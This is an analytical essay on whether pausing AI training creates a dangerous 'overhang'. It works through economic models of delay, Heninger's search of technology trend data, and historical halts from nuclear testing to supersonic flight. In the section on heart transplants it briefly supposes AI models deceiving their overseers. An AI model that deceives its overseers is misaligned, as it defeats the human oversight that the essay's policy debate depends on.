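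- First period: 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2
- Second period: 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63

Full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period, but it shows whether AI is harmful. If it is, people stop using it. If it isn't, they keep the benefit, so adoption gains 0.43 overall. With these numbers, it is worth adopting AI as long as the chance of harm is below 39%, compared with 25% if people learned nothing from using it. (The cut-off formula in the 2024 draft gives 61%, because of a slip in a sign.)

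If people can't stop using AI once they have started, they also suffer the harm in the second period. This subtracts another 0.81 on average, so the gain of 0.43 becomes a loss of 0.38. In Gans's model, someone who expects AI to do more good than harm should then adopt it more slowly than if there were nothing to learn. Someone who expects more harm than good may still want to allow a little use to find out.

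*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a research summary from Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. People would keep learning about these harms under a training-compute cap, because they could still use existing models. The argument is therefore a good reason not to ban those models, but a much weaker reason to train stronger ones. It doesn't apply to a disaster that kills everyone, since nobody could act on the lesson.

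In practice people learn both by waiting and by doing, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both. In its model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale back down. The company may care less than the public about harms, and the regulator doesn't know exactly what the company has learned. The regulator's best protection against the worst case is to limit how much the company can scale up in each period and revise the limit as new evidence comes in. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is also the only fully robust policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

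The limit could keep the technology where it is for years and then allow a large increase after good news. In this model, a fast climb can therefore be justified if the regulator has learned enough. But the model assumes that the company can't break the limit, which many critics of a pause doubt.

### Hurrying first and pausing late

Bostrom agrees with the critics that time near AGI is the most valuable, but concludes that developers should hurry now and pause briefly later. In the simplest of his models, which weigh AI risk against deaths during the wait, the best delay in years is

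*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of catastrophe if developers launch AGI today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. Bostrom sets *m*₀ at 2.5%, because people now alive have about 40 years left on average, and *m*₁ at about 0.07%, on the assumption that superintelligence will cure ageing.

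Carlsmith thinks 2.5% is too high. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. The table shows how much the difference matters when the starting risk is 20%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay if 2.5% die each year | Best delay if 0.75% die |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

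A 10% fall means that a 20% risk becomes 18% after a year. No constant death rate can match both the number of people dying now and the average time that people alive today have left, because most people die old. The lower rate, which matches current deaths, is more realistic for a delay of a few years. Over a decade it is too low, since the people alive today would be older by then.

Carlsmith also objects to leaving out future generations. If they count, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that some other catastrophe destroys civilisation first, which he puts at roughly 0.1% a year. Waiting would then be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year, and he thinks safety work could easily do that for at least a few years. Waiting would be more dangerous if existing AI made biological attacks much easier in the meantime.

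Bostrom's case for a late pause comes from a more detailed model, in which safety work moves at a moderate pace until developers can build AGI. It then moves very fast for weeks or months, because researchers can examine the real system and use it to help them. Progress stays fairly fast for about another year, then slows down. In many versions of the model, it is best to reach AGI quickly and then wait a few months or years before deploying it widely. In one version, where AGI would normally take five years, the best launch date comes after 1.3 years.

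In terms of the small model above, *w* is high just after developers reach AGI and lower before then. Critics who believe this have reason to oppose an early pause and support a late one. But the burst of safety progress is an assumption that nobody can test until AGI exists. If safety work went no faster with the finished system than before, a late pause would lose its advantage over an early one.

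The model also can't show whether an overhang is dangerous, because the risk it calculates depends on how long safety researchers have worked and at what stage, not on how fast AI improved or how many chips had accumulated. In the model, hurrying to AGI therefore adds risk only because researchers lose the safety work they would have done in the skipped years. Someone who shares Belrose's fear of sudden jumps would add a further risk for the speed itself, and might then prefer a slower approach.

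A late pause would also be hard to arrange. Bostrom likes the idea of the leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he notes that the leader is only a few months ahead. That might be enough time for the first burst of safety work, but not for the year of fairly fast progress he expects to follow.

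## What data on past technologies show

The calculations about late and early pauses use assumed numbers because nobody has ever halted AI worldwide and then restarted it. Other technologies have stalled and restarted, so if overhangs are common, their histories should include some. Heninger looked for examples in 2023 for AI Impacts and reported finding none.

### The search

Heninger used two datasets. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts' investigation of sudden progress has 21 case studies, most of which follow record performance. Together they gave him several hundred graphs.

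He looked for a clear trend, then a halt, then rapid growth back to the trend. Of the cases that fit, he counted only those where something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, had stopped progress and better inputs had driven the recovery.

Many of the graphs had no clear trend to return to. In many others, progress stalled and then resumed at the old pace or a slower one. Sudden leaps were rare, and they more often followed accelerating growth than stagnation. Heninger found only one technology that was halted by something external and then grew faster than before.

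### Racing cars and jet engines

The land speed record for cars, measured over a kilometre or a mile, rose steadily through the 1920s and 1930s. Industry then turned to more urgent work during the Second World War, and nobody set a new record between 1939 and 1947. Nobody improved on it much until 1963. In the next two years, drivers raised it from about 400 to about 600 miles an hour, but it still fell slightly short of the pre-war trend and soon stalled again.

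A car's top speed depends most on its engine, and engines had improved enormously in the meantime. Engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft during the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963.

The pattern of a halt followed by a leap fits the overhang objection better than the timing does. The leap began 18 years after the war ended in 1945, so it followed the arrival of a new engine on the market rather than the end of the halt. AI developers would not have to wait for new hardware after a cap on training compute was lifted, because they would already own the chips.

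Heninger also points out that the land speed record had little economic or military value, and even the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. If more had been at stake, somebody might have fitted a jet engine sooner, making progress smoother. A legal cap would prevent developers from moving sooner, so high stakes would only make them hurry once it ended. One reader of Heninger's post thought it would have been fairer to summarize the findings as no full matches and one near miss than as "No".

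### Stalls with technical causes

Optical fibre fits the overhang pattern better than racing cars do. Engineers rate a fibre link by multiplying the data it carries per second by the distance it covers. This figure followed a clear trend, stalled, rose quickly back to the trend and then stayed on it.

Heninger excludes fibre because nothing external caused its stall. Each generation of fibre technology improved quickly and then approached its limits, and engineers usually needed one major change to start the next. The fourth generation needed three changes at once, so it arrived late and brought a bigger improvement than usual.

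Particle accelerators, which smash particles together, show a similar pattern. Their record collision energy rose in three waves, beginning in about 1930, 1945 and 1970. Progress slowed as each design neared its limits and sped up when physicists found a better one.

Heninger is right to set these cases aside in a study of policy, since repealing a law doesn't produce a missing invention. But fibre is an example of a technology returning to its old trend after a stall, as the catch-up model assumes. Engineers were free to work on the obstacle during that stall. Under a cap, AI researchers could do the same only if they could study the obstacle in small training runs.

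### The million-fold cheaper reactor

Heninger's other argument is based on people's expectations, not past events. American nuclear reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules made them much more expensive to build. Supporters of nuclear power think looser rules could cut construction costs tenfold, back to their 1960s level. If the old trend had been continuing in the background, as in the catch-up model, loosening the rules would make reactors about a million times cheaper. Nobody predicts that, and Heninger takes this as a sign that people don't expect overhangs in other technologies.

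The million-fold figure comes from a trend fitted to just four years of data, 1963 to 1966. On that trend, costs would fall by about 18% a year, or roughly 100,000-fold by 2023. Actual costs rose tenfold, which accounts for the remaining factor of ten. Heninger concedes that the trend would probably not have lasted that long, and one commenter added that the cost of materials alone sets a much higher floor.

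A bigger weakness is that the overhang objection requires some input to keep improving during the restraint. If reactors got cheaper because builders gained experience, that source of progress ended when they stopped building. The absence of a million-fold overhang then shows only that premise 2 failed for nuclear power, not what would happen to a technology whose main input kept getting cheaper.

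According to the same commenter, the industry had still accumulated several generations of better reactor designs, most of which it has not used. If governments held nuclear power to the same safety standards as other power sources, the commenter expected slow growth at first, while the industry rebuilt its workforce, mines and factories, and faster growth later. Costs would never fall as far as they otherwise would have, and cheap solar power with storage might win the market first. Nuclear power therefore has an overhang of designs but lacks the factories to build them. A training-compute cap would have nearly the opposite effect, because chip factories would keep running.

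### How much the search can rule out

Finding one partial match in several hundred graphs may be only weak evidence that overhangs are rare, because a graph can test the objection only if something external halted the technology worldwide, an important input kept improving, and the halt then ended. Few technologies have met all three conditions. Heninger doesn't count how many of his series do, and there may be only a handful.

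Suppose that *n* series qualify and that none of them shows an overhang. If overhangs follow a share *f* of such halts, the chance of finding none is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest frequency that the data can't reject at the usual 95% level:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For five series, *f* is about 45%. The last column of the table gives the result of the same calculation for a search that finds one overhang, as Heninger's would if the land speed record counted as one.

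| Series that qualify | Upper bound if none shows an overhang | Upper bound if one does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 5 | 45% | 66% |
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.6% |

The data support the conclusion that overhangs almost never happen if every graph counts as a test, but if only five qualify, overhangs could still follow nearly half of all such halts, or two thirds if the racing cars count as an overhang. These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and five cases without an overhang are also consistent with a true frequency of zero. The calculation also assumes that AI resembles the technologies in the sample.

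Heninger concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, though he still considers an overhang plausible enough to worry about. Because there are so few real tests, his conclusion depends more on his explanations for the graphs, such as rules persisting and enthusiasm fading, than on the graphs themselves.

A reader of AI Impacts argued that AI may differ from many past technologies, where the bottleneck is research into the technology itself, which stops when people stop working on it. AI's bottleneck may be compute, which chipmakers would keep improving during a pause because other customers would keep paying them to. Ho and colleagues found that scale did more than better algorithms to improve language models, which gives this argument some support.

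Heninger replies that restricting AI would itself slow progress in chips. This reply fits the ban he had in mind, which would stop all progress in AI capabilities. It fits a cap on training compute less well, because the largest training runs use only a small share of the world's AI compute. In this respect, capped training runs are more like racing cars, which hardly affected the market for jet engines and were the one case in the search that showed a sudden jump.

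Another reader suggested studying what happens when patents on an important input expire. This is promising because a patent lapses completely on a publicly known date, so rivals can prepare. A patent is an imperfect match for a pause, though, because its owner can use the invention throughout and the frontier can keep advancing.

### New programs on old computers

In computing, hardware has sometimes got ahead of software without any ban. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) works out how small a computer could have beaten him with a better program.

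To imitate slower machines, the experimenter limited the number of positions that Stockfish 8, a much newer chess program, could examine. Over 10,000 matches against slowed versions of itself and older programs, Stockfish reached Kasparov's level at the speed of an ordinary 1994 desktop computer. The largest gap between the hardware people had and the hardware they needed was slightly more than ten years of progress, or two to three orders of magnitude. The gap shrank on the slowest machines, which can't play well with any program. The experiment ignored the small memories of old computers, so it may somewhat overstate how well they could have played.

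The AI researcher Paul Christiano asked for the reverse test, an old program on a new computer. In the first attempt, reported in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), a modern program won all 1,000 games against Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, so the gap between them could not be measured. A comparison of two versions of Stockfish gave a measurable result. The 2013 version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the 2021 version, while a good home computer had become only about 8 times as fast. The faster hardware closed 30% to 50% of the gap in playing strength, and better software accounted for the rest.

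Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran a similar contest on logic problems. The programs had to work out whether a long list of conditions could all be true together. They had up to 15 minutes for each of 200 problems, and the table shows how many each group of three programs solved.

| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Programs from 1996 to 2003 | 37 to 73 | 71 to 93 |
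| Programs from 2016 to 2019 | 77 to 106 | 188 to 195 |

Going by the best scores in the contest, a new computer alone added 20 solved problems, new software alone added 33, and both together added 122. An overhang of both chips and algorithms could likewise add more than the sum of their separate effects, although the size of the gain in the contest depends on how hard the chosen problems were. The contest also understates hardware progress, because it excluded programs that use many processors at once, as AI training does.

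Newer chess programs may do well partly because programmers designed them for newer computers. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* separates this adaptation from improvements that help on any computer. Under a training-compute cap, only the improvements that need bigger computers would add to the overhang.

Existing computers can run a better chess program the day it is written, so chess software can use spare hardware very quickly. After a pause, AI developers would have to train a new model before they could run it, whereas a conventional chess program doesn't need months of training.

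Chess also shows that a large gap between hardware and software can close without a jump. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, programs have improved fairly regularly since 1951, even though the hardware could have supported much stronger play. The gap closed gradually because programmers found better methods one at a time. Lifting a government cap is different because it removes the whole obstacle in a day.

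### Neural networks and graphics chips

The move to graphics chips that began modern AI is a closer parallel, because it involved training. Chipmakers built these chips for video games, and researchers had described their value for large machine-learning models by 2005. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) lists several neural networks that researchers trained on graphics chips in the following years. But most of the field took little notice until 2012, when a team at the University of Toronto used two graphics chips to train AlexNet, a network that labels images, in under a week.

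AlexNet mislabelled 16.4% of the images in an annual image-recognition competition, compared with at least 25% for every team in the previous two years. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* nevertheless finds that this improvement amounted to no more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

Better methods could have produced the same result with far less hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports that by 2019, researchers could match AlexNet with a 44th of the compute. If the newer methods ran equally well on AlexNet's two chips, training would have taken about three hours.

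Training compute grew much faster after researchers adopted graphics chips, but it didn't jump suddenly. Sevilla and colleagues find that it doubled about every 21 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards, with no visible jump between the two periods. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which is based on far fewer systems, gives a doubling time of 3.4 months from 2012. It also describes what limited researchers at each stage.

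| Period | Chips in a large training run | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2012 | Graphics chips uncommon | Few researchers used them |
| 2012 to 2014 | 1 to 8 | Little infrastructure for training on many chips |
| 2014 to 2016 | 10 to 100 | Each added chip helped less |
| 2016 to 2017 | Up to hundreds or more | New methods and faster connections raised the limit |

These growth rates give a rough measure of how quickly researchers used up spare computing power. At the rate in Sevilla and colleagues' data, training compute would take a little over four years to get 100 times above its old trend. At OpenAI's rate, it would take a little over two years. Both are longer than the three to 21 months calculated earlier for developers who have their chips ready when a pause ends.

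Developers would probably scale up faster after a pause than researchers did in the 2010s. They already know how to train on very many chips, though not at sizes above the cap, and they are convinced that scale helps. Fei-Fei Li, who created the image collection used to train AlexNet, recalls in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that earlier researchers "did not believe in data". Those researchers were also short of money rather than permission. Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending.

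Spending can change abruptly. In late 2015, large companies began to train models such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing Go, with roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as expected from the existing trend. Sevilla and colleagues see a clear break in the record for the largest training run at about that time, although they aren't sure that these models form a separate category. This is the best evidence from computing that a developer with enough chips, money and skill can increase training compute a hundredfold in one step.

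Even that case involved no legal limit. DeepMind chose to spend more, and other companies followed when they chose to, while smaller projects continued at their usual pace. If a government lifted a cap, all developers could increase their spending at once, and each would know that its rivals could too.

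## What happened after earlier bans and moratoria

AI Impacts looked for overhangs in graphs of past technologies, and the closest match it found was the land speed record. Graphs can miss a case if nobody kept the right data, so it also helps to examine halts that governments or professions imposed. The questions for each halt are what it covered, which inputs kept growing, how it ended, whether development then jumped, and whether people were in more danger afterwards.

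A jump alone doesn't support the overhang objection, because rivals and countries at war build quickly whether or not technology has accumulated. The timing of the jump helps identify its cause. Accumulated technology should produce a jump soon after the halt ends, and the new products should be much better than the old ones. A jump caused by rivalry should start when the threat appears, and spending should also rise on things that nobody had restricted.

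### The nuclear test moratorium

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty. Each country made its own promise to stop, and the promises covered only test explosions. Laboratories kept designing warheads, and engineers kept improving the missiles that would carry them.

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded the first bomb two days later. According to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the announcement, American officials had learned of it through intelligence channels before the broadcast. The yearly totals come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

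| Year | American tests | Soviet tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |

The two countries held 244 tests from 1959 to 1962, compared with 210 in the previous four years, although neither tested for two thirds of the later period. The Soviet total rose from 65 to 138, while the American total fell from 145 to 106. Whether testing fully caught up depends on the baseline, because the combined number of tests had been roughly doubling each year before the halt and did not return to that trend. The earlier growth was partly due to both sides hurrying to test before the halt began.

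When the United States and the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, the explosive power of their tests rose well above the old level. *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* (von Hippel, 2022) puts their atmospheric tests in 1961 and 1962 at 264 megatons, which is 60% of the total for all countries up to 1980. Its figures imply about 50 megatons for 1958. Four years of steady testing at that rate would have released about 200 megatons, so the total over the halt and the resumed testing was about a third higher.

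Part of this burst came from a real overhang. The White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), the text of a speech by President John F. Kennedy, reports that the Soviets had secretly prepared for many months. More than half of their tests were for developing new weapons, including more powerful warheads light enough for existing missiles to carry. Kennedy added that American scientists had repeatedly analysed the data from 1958 and could learn nothing more from it. Designers can make only limited progress without testing, so untried ideas accumulate until tests resume. AI researchers who couldn't test their methods above a compute cap would be in a similar position.

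The United States was much less ready. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle 1985), by a physicist who had helped to run the tests, describes how the task force at Eniwetok, a Pacific test site, shrank during 1959 from about 1,000 people to 20. American underground testing still resumed within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion, because the laboratories had kept their test staff busy with related work, such as research on using nuclear explosions for digging and on detecting secret tests. No similar work had sustained atmospheric testing, which took the Americans nearly eight months to restart.

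Even then, testing went badly. A high-altitude test called Bluegill succeeded only on the fourth attempt. On the second, the rocket burned on its launch pad and contaminated it with plutonium. The colleagues who completed Ogle's book after his death concluded that people and equipment stay ready only if they have useful related work in the meantime. They had a reason to stress the difficulties, because they wanted the country to stay ready to test. But the contrast between the two kinds of testing supports their conclusion. Under a training-compute cap, AI developers would be more like the underground testers, because they would still have plenty of related work.

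Rivalry explains the timing better than accumulated technology does. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, decided to resume testing in July 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. At the end of that month he told an American envoy that his scientists were pressing him to test and that the crisis had increased the pressure. They wanted to try a 100-megaton bomb, and he said they already had the rockets to lift it. But the bomb designer Andrei Sakharov openly objected that new tests would achieve little technically and would harm international security, according to *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, a history from the American Institute of Physics. The American burst of tests in 1962 was mainly a response to the Soviet one.

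The result was more dangerous, at least at first. The average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, roughly 5% of the dose from natural sources, according to *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, a 2000 report by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation. The risk to any one person was small, but everyone was exposed. Von Hippel estimates that radioactive carbon from all atmospheric tests will cause between 1.3 and 5.2 million serious illnesses over thousands of years. If the amount of carbon produced was proportional to explosive power, tests in 1961 and 1962 account for 60% of those illnesses.

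The burst of tests also helped to end atmospheric testing. Protests over fallout, together with the Cuban missile crisis, pushed the three governments into a 1963 treaty that allowed them to test only underground. Both sides of the debate over a pause can cite this episode, critics for the burst and supporters for the treaty.

### Battleships after the naval treaties

In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and to keep later ones below 35,000 tons. A second treaty extended the halt to the end of 1936. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave, so every navy had two years to prepare.

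Britain laid down two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day after the halt, and three more by the end of July. The United States began its first in October and Japan in November. The number of ships begun jumped as suddenly as the overhang objection predicts. But a battleship took about four years to build, so the first of the new British ships entered service in December 1940, the first American one in April 1941 and the first Japanese one in December 1941.

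The navies also did not try to build the ships they had missed. Britain's five new battleships in 1937 were fewer than the eight ships it had ordered in its 1909 programme alone. The United States finished ten battleships between 1941 and 1944, after finishing none for more than 17 years.

The new ships did benefit from technology developed during the halt. USS *West Virginia*, which entered service in 1923, had engines of about 29,000 horsepower and a top speed of 21 knots. USS *North Carolina*, the first American battleship built after the halt, was only slightly heavier but had 121,000 horsepower and could reach about 28 knots. Some of that difference arose because American admirals had earlier preferred slow ships with thick armour. But engineers had also spent the treaty years fitting better engines to cruisers and aircraft carriers, so they knew how to use them when battleship building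 resumed.

Other inputs shrank because the treaties left few orders for heavy guns and armour. British firms closed plants or let skilled workers go, and by the late 1930s Britain was buying armour plate for its warships from Czechoslovakia. Premise 2 failed here in the way that supporters of a pause expect, since the makers of those inputs had depended on the activity that the treaties stopped. The treaties also moved effort into aircraft carriers. The United States converted two unfinished battlecruisers into the carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, and carriers went on to matter more than battleships in the Pacific war.

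Most of the later growth was a response to the approaching war. Congress approved by far its largest naval expansion, about 1.3 million tons of new warships, in July 1940. That was three and a half years after the treaties lapsed but only a month after France surrendered to Germany. Armies and air forces, which the naval treaties had never limited, were growing just as abruptly. If navies had only been building the ships the treaties had prevented, the largest orders should have come in 1937.

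The end of the treaties probably added some danger. Japan's *Yamato*, built in secret, weighed about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit. The American programme also gave Japan's leaders a reason to fight soon, because they could see their fleet would be hopelessly outnumbered within a few years. A country has the same incentive if it expects a rival to use up an overhang faster than it can. But Japan was already at war in China and wanted an empire, and a steady supply of new battleships since 1922 seems very unlikely to have made the Pacific peaceful.

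### Heart transplants

In Cape Town in December 1967, the surgeon Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant, and the patient lived for 18 days. Surgeons around the world rushed to follow, performing about 100 transplants in 1968. Most of the patients died within months, usually because their immune systems attacked the new heart or because the drugs given to prevent this left them open to infection. By 1970 the yearly total was below 20.

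Most surgeons stopped performing heart transplants even though nobody had banned them. *The Courage to Fail* (1974), a study by the sociologists Renée Fox and Judith Swazey, called this a moratorium. A few hospitals continued, above all Stanford University's under Norman Shumway. His team got better at choosing patients, and in the early 1970s it began taking tiny samples of the new heart through a vein, which let doctors detect rejection before the patient became ill.

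Meanwhile, researchers at the Swiss drug company Sandoz had found a substance in a soil fungus that suppressed the immune attack while doing less damage to the body's defences against infection. Surgeons tried the drug, ciclosporin, in kidney patients in 1978, and Stanford began using it for heart transplants in 1980. American regulators approved it in November 1983. Heart transplants in the United States rose from 57 in 1980 to 172 in 1983, 346 in 1984, 719 in 1985 and 1,368 in 1986.

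The number of transplants jumped eightfold in three years, but this growth was far safer than the first rush. About a fifth of Stanford's patients in 1968 lived for a year, compared with about 80% of patients treated with ciclosporin. Because ciclosporin became available during the pause, the rapid resumption probably did less harm than uninterrupted growth would have done.

Stanford's one-year survival had already reached about two thirds by the late 1970s, before ciclosporin arrived, so most of the improvement came from a small team that kept operating and learning. Ciclosporin then let ordinary hospitals get good results without Stanford's long experience. New laws recognising brain death and insurers' growing willingness to pay would have raised the number of transplants even without the drug.

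How well the transplant case applies to AI depends largely on what improves during a pause. Ciclosporin suppressed the organ rejection that had been killing patients. More chips would make AI models stronger without making them safer, so a pause in which only chips improved would not be comparable. A closer match to ciclosporin would be a reliable way to detect whether a model is deceiving its overseers. The transplant case also suggests that a total halt can be a mistake, because surgeons learned most of what they needed from a few closely watched operations.

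The surgeons' pause also differs from an AI pause because no hospital could use a rival's delay to gain lasting power over the others. A surgeon who waited lost some prestige, but surgeons could wait for good results, and they had no set date that would encourage them all to restart at once.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. In July 1974 a committee of leading researchers, headed by Paul Berg of Stanford, asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments until they understood the hazards. These were experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would insert DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. The committee's letter only urged caution about inserting other animal DNA. AI Impacts describes the halt as covering all work with recombinant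 DNA, which is broader than what the committee requested.

The halt lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with a scale of precautions, under which riskier experiments needed stronger containment and the riskiest stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines required precautions ranging from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms, and for some experiments, the use of weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. That summer, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for about seven months.

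Laboratory methods kept improving during this period because most genetic research was never restricted. Biologists found more enzymes for cutting DNA, and in 1977 two teams published much faster ways to read it. Researchers also developed weakened bacteria because the guidelines called for them.

Progress after Asilomar was fast. Genentech, founded in 1976, helped to produce human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it for sale in 1982. But this speed seems to reflect the growth of a young field rather than a rebound from the moratorium. The moratorium lasted seven months, too short for much of a backlog to build up, and the rules that followed let some experiments go ahead sooner than others. The NIH relaxed these rules from 1979 onwards as evidence of safety came in, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. No known epidemic has come from this research.

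An AI pause could end as the recombinant DNA moratorium did, with the least worrying training runs resuming first and larger ones following only as the evidence allowed. This was easier with recombinant DNA because the scientists whose work would stop had proposed the halt themselves, and very few companies yet had money at stake. Biologists could also test whether a weakened bacterium survived outside the laboratory, while nobody has an equally simple test of whether a new AI model is safe.

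### Four shorter cases

Prohibition is the clearest example of a ban that a government lifted almost completely. The United States outlawed making and selling alcoholic drinks from January 1920 to December 1933. Factory methods improved a great deal in those years, and brewers and distillers abroad kept working, so an overhang was possible. AI Impacts looked for data on production costs before and after the ban but found no comparable figures. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level when the ban began, then recovered to 60% or 70% as bootleggers got organised. It stayed about the same just after repeal and took roughly another decade to return to its old level. Poverty and strict controls in many states may have held it down. Demand for alcohol is also limited, however good the machinery, whereas demand for AI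 has no obvious ceiling.

German rearmament was the worst outcome. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men from 1920 and banned it from having tanks, military aircraft and submarines. The German army secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union, and German submarine designers kept working through a front company in the Netherlands. Other countries' weapons also improved, and during the Depression Germany had idle factories and about six million unemployed. In March 1935 Adolf Hitler openly rejected the limits and announced an army of 36 divisions, about 550,000 men, and no other power enforced the treaty.

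The secret work saved Germany time, and because it started late, it bought modern aircraft instead of keeping old ones. But the build-up was so large because the government spent heavily on it. The historian Adam Tooze, in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), puts military spending at less than 1% of national output when Hitler took power in 1933 and almost 20% five years later. A government that wanted war would have armed heavily with or without an overhang. The lesson for a pause is more about evasion and enforcement than about overhang, because the other powers let the restrictions collapse while they were still strong enough to enforce them.

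In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, experiments that could make influenza and the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS more dangerous or easier to catch. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, about half of which were later allowed to continue. It applied only to federal money, so private and foreign laboratories were free to carry on. Tools for building and reading viral genes kept getting cheaper, but there was no burst of federally funded research when case-by-case review replaced the pause in December 2017. By early 2019 officials had approved just two influenza projects under the new system. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new halt to funding for the most dangerous work until officials wrote a stricter policy. Experts still disagree about whether such research makes people safer, so nobody can say with confidence whether the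 2014 pause did.

In 1973 the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise of sonic booms. Concorde still crossed the Atlantic between 1976 and 2003, but the ban closed most of the American market to any successor. Engines, materials and computer-aided design have improved since 1973. In January 2025 Boom Supersonic's XB-1, a small test aircraft, broke the sound barrier over California without an audible boom on the ground.

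In June 2025 Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban and replace it with limits on noise. The order called for a proposed noise standard by December 2026 and a final one six months later. In 2026 the change from a speed limit to a noise limit was still under way, and no airline had a supersonic aircraft to fly. Half a century of better inputs has probably left some overhang, but a manufacturer still needs years to design, test and certify an airliner. If supersonic travel grows quickly in the 2030s, it will be a useful example of what can happen when milder rules replace a long ban.

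### The cases side by side

These eight cases appear here because they resemble an AI pause in some way or because people cite them in arguments about one. They are not a random sample, so the number of jumps among them can't show how often overhangs follow halts. It may matter more that the three jumps that put people in greater danger all occurred between military rivals, and that each time a government abandoned the restraint while its rivals were still observing it or trying to preserve it.

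| Case | What the halt covered | Inputs that kept growing | How it ended | Did development jump? | More dangerous afterwards? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Test explosions | Warhead designs and missiles | The Soviet Union resumed two days after announcing that it would | Yes, from both stored designs and rivalry | Yes, until the 1963 treaty |
| Battleships, 1922–36 | Nearly all new battleships | Engines and aircraft, but not British gun and armour making | Japan left after two years' notice | Yes, mostly from rivalry and war | Yes, though war was coming anyway |
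| Heart transplants, about 1970–80 | Most operations, by surgeons' own choice | Drugs, monitoring and experience at a few hospitals | Gradually, as results improved | Yes, once a key drug had matured | No, much safer |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Some gene-splicing experiments | Laboratory methods and weakened bacteria | Graded safety rules replaced it | No, fast but ordinary growth | No known epidemic |
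| US Prohibition, 1920–33 | Making and selling alcoholic drinks | Factory methods and foreign production | Repeal, with state controls | No | No sign of it |
| German rearmament, 1920–35 | Army size, tanks, aircraft and submarines | Foreign technology, secret training and designs | Germany broke the treaty and nobody enforced it | Yes, mostly from spending | Yes |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | US federal funding for some virus experiments | Tools for building and reading genes | Case-by-case review replaced it | No | Experts disagree |
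| Supersonic flight over US land, from 1973 | Civil flights faster than sound | Engines, materials and computer-aided design | Noise limits due to replace it under a 2025 order | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |

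## Forms of restraint meant to limit the overhang

Several proposals for AI try to make restraint less likely to end suddenly, as it did in the three military cases, or to reduce the harm if it does. The overhang objection depends on all of its premises, so a policy has to make only one of them false.

| Design | Premise it attacks | What can still pile up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A ceiling on training compute that rises every year | The restraint ends suddenly | Chips, if the stock grows faster than the ceiling |
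| A limit on the share of chips used for research | The restrained input falls further and further behind | Nothing beyond a fixed gap |
| A limit on chip production | The other inputs keep growing | Money and chip designs |
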